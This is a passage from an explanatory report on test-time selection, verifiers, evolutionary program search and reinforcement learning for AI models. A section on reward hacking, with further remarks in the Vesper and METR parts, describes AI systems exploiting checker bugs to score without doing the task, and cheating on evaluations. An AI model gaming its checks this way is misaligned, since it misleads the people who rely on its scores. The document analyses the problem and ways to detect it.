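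A learned scoring model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, tested a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 441 geometry problems, 406 of which a specialised solver had failed to solve. Their selector scored each attempt, added up the scores for each answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but selection accuracy only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

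The selector failed mainly when correct answers were rare. It chose the correct answer 4.9% of the time when that answer appeared once among the 16 attempts, 13.5% when it appeared twice, and 75.6% when it appeared three or more times. Choosing the single highest-scoring attempt worked better when the correct answer appeared once (14.8%) or twice (26.6%), but worse when it appeared more often (67.7%). If the model first solves a problem between its ninth and sixteenth attempts, the pool tends to contain only one or two correct answers, which both methods usually miss. Yue and Qu add that a larger pool can also contain more convincing wrong answers.

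A correct final number can come from bad reasoning. Yue and Qu took 195 problems that the model had solved at least once and had GPT-5.4 examine one solution with the correct answer for each. GPT-5.4, which wasn't told which answers were correct, judged the reasoning sound in 12 cases, faulty in 181 and uncertain in two. People who reviewed 20 of these verdicts agreed with all of them. The true number of sound solutions may be somewhat higher, because about 12% of the rejections in the study involved details of the diagram that the written problem didn't fully settle. Comparing final answers is a poor check for a user who needs a proof, though the faulty reasoning may not matter to someone who only needs a number.

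### Combining weak checkers

One response to these results is to combine several poor checkers into a better one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, combines 33 learned scoring models and language models acting as judges. Choosing from the same attempts, majority vote was correct 72.2% of the time and Weaver 87.7%. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, was 91.9%, so better selection could have added at most 4.2 percentage points.

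A plain average of ten highly ranked scoring models reached only 69.1%, because it gave inaccurate checkers as much weight as accurate ones. Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy largely without knowing which attempts are correct, based on the idea that accurate checkers agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose three checkers make their mistakes independently and are as good at recognising correct attempts as wrong ones. Checkers A and B agree on 74% of attempts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be twice each checker's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For each pair, twice the rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of the two values:

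*ab* = 0.48, *ac* = 0.32, *bc* = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.64. If A is better than guessing, *a* is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. A's approval multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by nine, while a rejection by C divides them by only 2.3, so A's approval outweighs two rejections by checkers like C.

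Weaver solves a more general version of these equations. It also discards the worst checkers and uses known answers to about 1% of the questions to estimate how often attempts are correct. Running 33 checkers takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the combined score. This model kept over 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

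Combining judges' verdicts relies on the assumption that their mistakes are independent, which may not hold. Iyengar examined eight of the judges in Weaver's published data and found that a third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of them. For these answers, asking more judges mostly repeats the error. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and barely changed selection accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine calls instead of one raised selection accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

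Weaver's score also worked better in some settings than in others. When Iyengar used it to choose one attempt for each of 646 GPQA questions, about 43% of the choices were correct, compared with 46–49% when a single judge chose. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1%, but on a subset of GPQA and with attempts by a newer model, so the results aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that developers should test a combined checker again before using it on different questions or with a different model.

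### Comparing attempts and checking steps

Comparing two attempts can be easier than scoring each one on its own. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, show how even an unreliable comparison can become useful. If each comparison is right with probability ½ + σ, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority of *r* comparisons is wrong is at most

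e^(−2*r*σ²)

If a single comparison is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, the majority verdict of 101 comparisons is right about 98% of the time. But if a comparison goes wrong because the judge lacks information, the errors aren't independent, and repeating the comparison won't help.

The small model GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0% of the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt, and 79.0% at least once in eight attempts. To choose among the eight attempts, models first rejected those that looked wrong and then compared the rest in pairs, without seeing the hidden tests that decided the final score. The chosen attempts fixed 76.4% of the faults.

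In a separate experiment, the judge selected from a fixed pool of attempts by another model. Giving it access to the project's code raised the share of faults fixed from 67.0% to 69.6%. Coverage stayed at 79.2%, so all the improvement came from better selection.

The last column compares the four studies by the share of the possible gain that each selector achieved. This share is the selector's improvement over a single attempt, divided by the improvement a perfect checker would have given.

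| Study and method | Attempts | One attempt correct | Chosen attempt correct | Coverage | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bay and Yearick: vote, mathematics | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| Yue and Qu: scored vote, geometry | 16 | 24.2% | 38.0% | 68.9% | 31% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues: 33 checkers, mixed questions | 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Sunkaraneni and colleagues: comparisons, software faults | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |

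Better methods explain part of the difference. On Weaver's questions, a majority vote would have achieved only 16% of the possible gain. But the two successful studies also used models that were right about two thirds of the time on a single attempt, so most pools contained many correct answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble on a harder set of competition problems because few of the attempts were correct. There is still little evidence that selection works well on problems a model rarely solves.

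Checking each step of an attempt could help with such problems. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds in about one complete attempt in a thousand. If a checker confirms each correct step, the model needs about two tries per step, or about 20 in total.

The checker's mistakes add up, though. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if each step goes wrong with probability ε, a solution with *L* steps fails with probability at most *L* × ε. A 1% error rate over 20 steps could spoil up to 20% of solutions. A checker for finished work may also be useless for unfinished work. A project's tests show whether a repair works, for example, but they may fail after every edit until the last one. Most of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiments concern choosing between finished attempts, so they provide little evidence about choosing between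 steps.

### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Developers have to divide their budget between attempts and checks. Iyengar proposes a trial run on a small set of problems with known answers. The trial measures how often each model is right, how often the checker errs and how often different models fail on the same problems. Developers can then use the success formula to predict which combination of models, attempts and checks will work best within the budget.

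On new problems, the predicted best choice came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

Results for software agents show that fixed rules for accepting attempts fail because the best rule depends on how many attempts the agent has. An agent that attempted each fault once fixed 32.5% of them. When a learned checker held back the repairs it scored as unlikely to work, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good repairs and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient pass mark worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

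The formula also shows that it makes sense to stop once an attempt passes a pass-or-fail checker, because further attempts don't make the submitted one any more likely to be correct. In a simulation using data from a programming benchmark, stopping at the first pass saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success rate. Iyengar's approach requires problems with known answers that resemble the real ones, so it is least useful where nobody has a trustworthy way to check answers.

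### Reward hacking

A checker usually measures a *proxy*, something that stands in for what its designers want. For example, passing a test suite is a proxy for working software. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because selection favours whatever scores well, including attempts that benefit from the checker's mistakes.

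Random errors alone can produce a mild form of the problem. In the made-up task from earlier, the quality of attempts averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. If the checker's score equals the true quality plus a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10, the best-scoring of 1,000 attempts gets about 96 points on average, but its true quality is only about 73. A perfect checker would have found an attempt worth 82. Selection still helps, since 73 is well above 50, but half of the winner's apparent lead over the average attempt comes from the checker's random error.

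The damage is greater when a few attempts can fool the checker completely. Suppose instead that the checker scores every attempt exactly, except for one in 1,000 that exploits a bug to get 100 points for worthless work.

| Attempts | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner uses the bug | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 1% | 65 |
| 100 | 77 | 10% | 68 |
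| 1,000 | 94 | 63% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

As the number of attempts grows, the score keeps rising, but the true quality rises slightly and then falls sharply. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. A scoring bug that hardly matters with ten attempts can determine which attempt is chosen from 10,000.

Making more attempts doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. Iyengar proves that if a system submits its highest-scoring attempt, then as it makes more attempts, its accuracy approaches the share of correct attempts among those with the very highest scores. If nearly all of these are correct, making more attempts remains worthwhile. Developers can check for over-optimisation with a second checker that plays no part in selection, which is how the larger set of HumanEval tests was used. If scores rise on the first checker but not on the second, the system is probably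 exploiting the first.

Researchers in digital evolution encountered reward hacking long before language models. They make random changes to programs or simulated creatures, score the results with a formula called a *fitness function*, and copy the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes about surprising results, chosen from 90 submitted by researchers in the field.

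Some of these anecdotes are about fitness functions that didn't measure what the researcher wanted. For example, a researcher trying to evolve a robot that walks steadily might reward the distance it travels before it falls. A very tall robot could then score well by toppling forwards without taking a step. In other anecdotes, evolution exploited previously unknown bugs in software or hardware. In others, it found welcome solutions that researchers hadn't expected or had thought impossible.

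The collection can't show how often reward hacking happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking stories. They also note that researchers usually treated such results as a nuisance, fixed the bug and left the episode out of their publications, so the published record probably understates the problem. But the anecdotes show that random changes and a flawed score are enough to produce reward hacking, without intelligence or intent.

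Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what AI systems can do. In June 2026 METR, which tests AI models' abilities, published estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

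### The evaluation problem

A chess program can get a trustworthy score after every game even when it plays far better than any person, but no such score exists for general ability. Genewein and colleagues list this "evaluation problem" among the obstacles that could slow AI progress beyond the human level. Developers would need a numerical measure that gives frequent feedback, covers general intelligence and still works for systems that outperform people. Without one, processes meant to improve AI systems repeatedly may stall or make them worse.

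The checkers described above each meet only part of this requirement. Proof assistants can check work beyond the human level, but only in formal mathematics. People can judge a wider range of work, but they are slow and may miss mistakes in reasoning they can't follow. A benchmark of questions with known answers gives quick feedback, but someone must already be able to establish the answers.

Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI systems to write new tests and to help people judge difficult work. This would make evaluation faster, but they consider it an open problem whether it can also be general and safe enough. One difficulty, shown by the mathematics answers that fooled six of Iyengar's eight judges, is that AI checkers can share blind spots. Agreement between them is then weak evidence that an answer is right.

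## Building on the best attempts: evolutionary program search

A system can take its best attempt so far, make many altered versions of it, keep the best of those, and repeat the process. This lets later attempts build on earlier ones, which doesn't happen when a system makes many separate attempts and picks the best. The method is called *evolutionary program search* when the attempts are programs and a language model proposes the changes. A person supplies a starting program and a checker that scores every program.

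### Why several rounds can beat one

If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 attempts is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. A system could instead split the 10,000 attempts into 100 rounds of 100, starting each new round from the last round's winner. The best of 100 attempts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If each round's attempts scatter around the last winner's quality as widely as the first attempts scattered around the original mean, each round adds about 2.5 standard deviations, and 100 rounds add about 250.

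No real search gains 250 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that new attempts inherit all of the winner's lead, but most changes to a good program make it worse. If the average change lowers the score by one standard deviation, each round adds 1.5 instead of 2.5. Some of the winner's lead may also come from errors in the checker's score, and that part doesn't carry over to the next round.

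The calculation also assumes that fresh variation never runs out. If the spread of quality shrinks by 10% each round, the total gain levels off at about 25 of the original standard deviations. If the spread halves each round, the total is only about 5. If it falls to a third of its previous size each round, the total is about 3.8, and the single large round does slightly better.

The spread tends to shrink as a program approaches the best possible result. Many changes can speed up a slow, badly written program, but once it runs almost as fast as the hardware allows, nearly every change slows it down or makes no difference.

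Rounds also take longer than separate attempts, because they must happen in order. Even with enough hardware to run all of a round's attempts at once, 100 rounds take about 100 times as long as one.

### The search, step by step

*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of evolutionary program search that covers most existing systems.

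1. The system chooses one or more parent programs from an archive of programs it has already scored.
2. It builds a prompt from the task description, the parents' code and notes on what has worked or failed.
3. A language model writes a changed program, the child.
4. The checker runs the child and scores it.
5. The system adds the child and its score to the archive and returns to step 1.

How the system chooses parents has a large effect on the search. Always choosing the highest-scoring program brings quick progress, but every later program then refines the same idea. Choosing at random preserves more ideas but uses most attempts on poor programs, so most systems mix the two methods.

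In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) drew 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs and 30% from the rest. A program in the top fifth was therefore about nine times as likely to become a parent as one below it.

Even with a mixed rule, a search can settle on an idea too early. In a search for a program that packs parcels into a van, one approach might fill 80% of the space early on but never do better. Another might start at 60% but could reach 95% after many improvements. A search that favours high scores will usually abandon the second approach before it catches up.

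*Islands* are a common guard against this. The system divides its programs into separate populations and chooses the parents of each island's new programs only from that island. An approach with a weak start can then develop on one island while a different approach dominates another. Periodically, the system copies the best programs between islands so that useful discoveries spread. Ishibashi and colleagues used five islands arranged in a ring, and after every 50 programs they copied the top 10% from each island to its neighbours.

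Dividing the search among five islands gives each only a fifth of the attempts. Islands also don't guarantee different ideas, because the same language model writes all the programs. *SEAEVO* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an archive can fill up with programs that look different but use the same strategy. Scores alone don't show when a whole family of strategies has stopped improving.

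Luo and colleagues address this by having the model describe each program's strategy in words. The system sorts these descriptions into five groups, and every ten rounds a language model lists which strategies are still improving, which have stalled and which the search has hardly tried. Adding this method to existing search systems improved the results in most settings, by an average of 20.6% on four problems in computer systems, but they ran each configuration only three times. Leleu and colleagues also tracked the ideas behind each program and attribute most of their improvement to learning which ideas to avoid.

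### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) established the method. It evolved short pieces of code, and its best-known result was on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the previous best was 496.

Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that FunSearch needed 2,000,000 programs and $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing to find a single admissible set, a structure that mathematicians use to build large cap sets.

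AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, could change whole codebases instead of short functions. By Smith's account, it equalled or beat the best known solutions on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and set a new best on about 20%. In one case, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The earlier method, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needs 49. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed what AlphaEvolve's searches cost.

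In a mathematical follow-up published in 2025, Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to rediscover or improve solutions to a range of problems. Leleu and colleagues caution that judging the originality of such solutions takes expert effort, and that it is unclear how many of the successes are general advances in algorithms and how many are improvements specific to one problem.

ShinkaEvolve (2025) is designed to need fewer attempts. It rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones and learns which of several language models to use for the next proposal. Smith reports that it found record-level solutions to several tasks, with as few as 150 attempts in the best cases. But Smith's run on a genetics problem took 1,179 evaluations, and the programs Smith tested from it did slightly worse than the results of two similar systems.

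AlphaEvolve and its relatives keep the language model's weights fixed and store what the search has learned only in the archive and the prompt. TTT-Discover (2026) also trains the model on the problem it is working on. If the training works, it raises the average quality of new proposals, so the search depends less on rare good ones. This requires extra training for each problem, and a model adapted to one problem may be no better at the next.

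### Low-cost searches and weak records

By 2026 people could run such searches for tens of dollars. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to study grids of zeros and ones. The aim is to include as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns crossing in nine ones. Mathematicians call this maximum a *Zarankiewicz number*.

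The language model wrote programs that each built two grids. The first grid had to obey the rule and earned a point for every 1 it contained. The search doubled this score if the grid tied the best so far and quadrupled it if the grid set a new best. The second grid could break the rule, but earned up to half a point for breaking it less often than a random grid. This partial credit rewarded programs that were getting close to a better valid grid.

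Bhan and colleagues searched 51 grid sizes, making at least 300 proposals and spending about $15 to $30 on each. Nobody knew the answer for 44 of the sizes. The search settled three of these by finding grids that matched an upper limit other mathematicians had proved. One of these grids has 11 rows, 21 columns and 116 ones.

For the other 41 sizes, the search found valid grids, each of which sets a lower bound on the true number. It's hard to say how good these grids are, because Bhan and colleagues knew of no earlier published ones to compare them with. The seven sizes with known answers are a better test, and the search reached the known answer for four of them and fell short for three. Bhan and colleagues point out that many of the 41 new grids may be the best possible, but the three misses suggest that some aren't.

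A comparison with old records can also mislead. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports spending $27.72 to break ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles in a square. The task is to choose the circles' sizes and positions so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Sander's system started from a simple optimisation program and asked the language model Claude Fable 5.1 for a complete replacement in each of 14 further iterations. It kept a replacement only if the total score over 12 problems rose. The run took about eight hours on a home computer and beat the records on the website Packomania by 2.4% to 5.4%.

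However, the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the language model proposed anything, and it accounts for at least three quarters of the total gain over them. The old records were weak. The record for 101 circles was 5.164, while the record for 102 was only 5.055. Adding a tiny circle in a gap of the 101-circle arrangement would have beaten the 102-circle record. The old records for 103, 105 and 106 circles were also below the 101-circle record.

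The language model itself raised the total over the 12 problems from 59.39 to 59.98, or about 1%. Nearly all of this gain came in the first five iterations, which cost $4.96 and added 0.57. The next nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02, because the search had almost stopped producing new variation. Sander calculates that a rule for detecting this would have stopped the search after the ninth iteration, saving half the money and lowering the total by only 0.006.

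### More attempts or better ones

The same task with 26 circles has a much stronger record, and several research groups have used it as a test. Ishibashi and colleagues used it to compare OpenEvolve with their own system, Vesper. OpenEvolve gets each new program from a language model in a single reply. Vesper uses a coding agent, which can run its program, read the errors and fix them before submitting it. Each system could use 40 million tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. The table shows the best score from two runs.

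| Method | Programs per run | Cost per run | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | – | 2.6340 |
| AlphaEvolve | – | – | 2.6358 |
| OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2-Codex | 1,510 | $245 | 2.5414 |
| Vesper with GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | $391 | 2.6360 |
| Vesper with GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | 110 | $42 | 2.6359 |

Where people have already searched hard, the gains are tiny. AlphaEvolve and Vesper both beat the best human result by less than 0.1%.

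Vesper did better than OpenEvolve with fewer than a third as many programs. OpenEvolve still did worse when Ishibashi and colleagues raised its budget to match Vesper's. With the ordinary GPT-5.2 model, it tried 4,239 programs and reached only 2.502.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that using tokens to think longer about each program works better than using them to generate more programs. But Vesper's agents also ran tests while they worked, so each of the 452 programs could have gone through several uncounted rounds of trial and error. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of thinking from that of testing.

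Checker errors do more damage in a search with many rounds than in a single round, because a program that exploits an error can become the parent of many others. Without a guard against such exploits, some of Vesper's programs scored above ten billion on a task where the best legitimate score is about 2.6. When Ishibashi and colleagues added a second agent to look for these exploits, it rejected between 8% and 17% of the programs written with the stronger model and none of those written with the weaker one.

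### Whether reasoning can replace attempts

Smith aimed to show that a system working like a scientist could need far fewer attempts. Before each change, an AI agent wrote down a hypothesis and predicted the score. It then wrote the code, tested it and explained any difference from the prediction. If progress stalled, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

The task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins attach to. Given one real binding sequence and one scrambled one, the resulting program ranked the real one higher 84.2% of the time, averaged over 132 proteins, compared with 80.3% for STREME, a standard tool. It also ran 11 times faster than STREME.

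Smith's search used about 2,100 runs of an AI agent, which Smith contrasts with FunSearch's two million programs. The comparison is weak because the two systems worked on different problems, and nobody knows how many attempts either would need on the other's. The attempts also differed in size, since Smith's runs used 106,000 tokens on average and FunSearch's programs were short functions. The difference in cost was far smaller than the thousandfold difference in attempts. Smith's search cost a few hundred dollars, and FunSearch's cost $800 to $1,400.

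Smith then ran a controlled experiment that contradicted the original idea. He tested ten versions of the system, most of which left out some part of the scientific method, and ran each ten times. As a baseline, Smith collected about 200 programs from agents that each made one attempt without seeing any earlier ones, and calculated the expected best score among 15 of them. The table compares this baseline with the full system and with a minimal loop, in which the agent saw only the task, the scoring interface, a starting program and its last attempt. The practice scores are averages after 15 scored attempts. The last column gives the best score on new data among the tested programs of each kind.

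| Method | Tokens per run | Practice score | Best score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 15 separate attempts | about 15 million | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 7 million | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Full scientific method | 111 million | 0.794 | 0.877 |

The full system used over seven times as many tokens as the separate attempts and got a lower practice score. Across the versions that predicted scores, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and that rate didn't improve during a run.

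The minimal loop clearly beat the separate attempts on the practice data, which supports the case for rounds, but on new data the best programs from all three methods were almost equal. In one run of another version, the score on new data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the practice score kept climbing. Later programs had inherited improvements that worked only on the practice data.

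Smith concludes that such systems mainly sample and recombine what the model learned in training, and that elaborate reasoning adds little. The experiment tested one model, GLM-4.7, on one task, and most comparisons stopped after 15 attempts, far fewer than FunSearch or AlphaEvolve make. The minimal loop also used a different prompt from the separate attempts, which may explain part of its lead.

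The experiment casts doubt on the value of adding a formal routine of hypotheses and predictions to a model that already makes informed guesses. It does not show that blind variation is enough, because a single attempt by the trained model already scored 0.76 to 0.78 on average.

Smith's results are compatible with those of Ishibashi and colleagues. Vesper's agents could use their extra tokens to run and repair code, whereas much of the cost of Smith's full system came from rereading its accumulated notes. Ishibashi and colleagues also let agents consult a database of earlier attempts and found no clear benefit. Better information from the checker did help in Smith's simple loop without the scientific routine, where telling the agent its result on each case, instead of only its overall score, raised the average best practice score from 0.823 to 0.861.

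### Open problems with no partial credit

Evolutionary search works best when the score distinguishes a slightly better attempt from a slightly worse one. A proof checker that scores a complete proof only as accepted or rejected gives much less guidance. It can locate an error, but it doesn't measure how close a failed proof was to a successful one.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how well AI agents do under these conditions. From the problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent had to prove or disprove each statement in the proof assistant Lean. It had one attempt at each problem, during which it could revise its work any number of times within limits of $300 and 72 hours.

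A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, varying the agent's setup and allowing larger budgets. These attempts were less systematic and don't count towards the benchmark score. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

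The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, and most of the money went on attempts that failed. The model solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but two others in only one attempt out of three. It made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved. If those attempts are typical, its average chance of success on these problems is probably below 2% per attempt, and it may be far lower for many of them.

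Requiring a proof in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Much of that work went into proving an established result that Lean's library didn't yet include. A model might therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

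A fixed list of problems also avoids the selective reporting that affects many accounts of AI discoveries. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, which makes it impossible to calculate a success rate. The paper also describes an earlier project that ran a proof-searching agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in a public Lean collection. The agent settled nine, or about 2.5%, although nobody had selected the statements for difficulty or interest.

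The limit GPT-6 Astra reached applied to that model, setup and budget. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

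## Training on what succeeded

Evolutionary program search usually keeps its discoveries in an archive, while reinforcement learning builds what worked into the model's weights, where it can help with later problems. If training raises a model's chance of solving a type of problem from 1% to 50%, the average number of attempts per solution falls from 100 to 2.

### A single training update

Developers of language models often use a method known as group relative policy optimisation. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, start from a version that works like this:

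1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem.
2. A checker scores each attempt, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
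5. The updated model moves on to new attempts, and the process repeats.

In practice each update combines groups from many problems. Khatri and colleagues' standard setting was 48 problems with 16 attempts each.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

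The simplest possible model shows what such an update does. It chooses between a method that always works and one that always fails, and it currently picks the working one 25% of the time. Its only weight, θ, is the logarithm of the odds of picking the working method, which starts at ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. Each attempt pushes θ by its advantage times 0.75 if it used the working method, and by its advantage times −0.25 if it used the other. The average push is

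(2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × (−0.25) × (−0.25)) / 8 = 0.1875

Adding this amount to θ raises the chance of picking the working method from 25% to about 29%. If later groups succeed at exactly the model's current rate, the chance passes 50% after six updates and 90% after 18.

A model may write thousands of tokens per attempt, and the standard method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore makes the wrong steps in a successful attempt more likely along with the good ones, and only averaging over many attempts separates them. Training also reinforces anything else that passes the checker, including faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer and reward hacking.

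If all eight attempts fail, the average score is 0 and every advantage is 0. If all eight succeed, the average is 1 and every advantage is again 0. In both cases the weights don't change, so the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of *p*, the chance that a group of *n* attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures when *p* is 50%, but only an 8% chance when *p* is 1% or 99%. When *p* is one in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred is useful for training.

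Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they left uniform groups out of the calculation and permanently dropped any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which compared training sets using the same number of attempts, problems of medium difficulty gave the best average results on five mathematics benchmarks. (RLVR stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", meaning training with an automatic checker.)

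### Self-play and human practice

Games can supply problems of the right difficulty automatically. A system that plays against an equally strong copy of itself wins about half the time, and its opponent improves as fast as it does.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go this way, starting from random play. Its network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search through possible continuations improved on the suggestions. The network then learned to predict both the search's choice and the winner, so it learned from every move as well as from the final result. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

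AlphaZero used the same approach for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. It played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four. DeepMind used thousands of processors to play the games in parallel. Playing them one after another would have taken more than five years, even at four seconds a game.

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, using a restricted set of characters. By then it had played about 45,000 years of game time over ten months, by OpenAI's count.

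The table compares two of these systems with hypothetical professionals. The Go player plays ten games a day for 15 years, and the Dota player plays eight hours a day for ten years.

| Learner | Calendar time | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days | 4.9 million games |
| Go professional | 15 years | 55,000 games |
| OpenAI Five | 10 months | 45,000 years of play |
| Dota professional | 10 years | 3.3 years of play |

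AlphaGo Zero learned about 1,800 times faster than a Go professional in calendar time, but played about 90 times as many games. OpenAI Five learned 12 times faster than a Dota professional, but needed about 13,500 times as much play.

The comparison isn't quite fair. AlphaGo Zero became far stronger than any person, so some of its games built skill that no professional has. People also learn from teachers and from records of other people's games, which AlphaGo Zero didn't have. Still, the gap in experience is so large that these systems almost certainly learned much less from each game than people do. Their speed came from playing many games quickly and in parallel. On a task where each attempt takes a month, a learner that needs 90 times as many attempts could easily be slower.

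### How far parallel learning can go

A training program can process many attempts at once, but its updates have to happen in order, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. Each update is based on a set of examples called a *batch*. In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked out how much time a larger batch can save.

Each example gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights. Averaging over a batch of *B* examples divides the variance of the noise by *B*, which allows a larger and more accurate step. Once the average is almost exact, further examples add very little. If *C* is the *critical batch size*, where this turning point comes, then

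updates needed = *S*_min × (1 + *C*/*B*)

examples needed = *E*_min × (1 + *B*/*C*)

Here *S*_min is the fewest updates needed to reach a given level of skill when each update can use unlimited examples. *E*_min is the fewest examples needed to reach that level when the number of updates is unlimited. The critical batch size *C* equals *E*_min/*S*_min.

| Batch size | Updates, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
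|---|---|---|
| *C*/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| *C* | 2 | 2 |
| 10*C* | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100*C* | 1.01 | 101 |

Suppose a task needs at least 10,000 updates and each takes a minute, whatever the batch size. Training at the critical batch size then takes two weeks. A batch ten times larger cuts the time to about seven and a half days but uses 5.5 times as many examples in total. No amount of hardware can bring the training time below 10,000 minutes, or just under a week.

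The critical batch size varies enormously between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured averages of about 200 images for recognising handwritten digits, 15,000 images for the harder ImageNet photographs, and 400 to 8,000 frames for simple Atari video games. They measured 3 million frames for a one-on-one version of Dota and estimated more than 8 million for the full game. The critical batch size also grows during training, from 50,000 to 3 million frames in one-on-one Dota, because the system learns the easy lessons first and later ones are harder to pick out from the noise.

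These measurements support the argument that AI systems can learn quickly from many attempts at once, since harder tasks seem to allow more parallel learning. By a related measure of noise, training on Dota could use batches about a thousand times larger than training on Atari, but it didn't need nearly a thousand times as many updates. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that much of the extra computing needed for stronger models may therefore be done in parallel.

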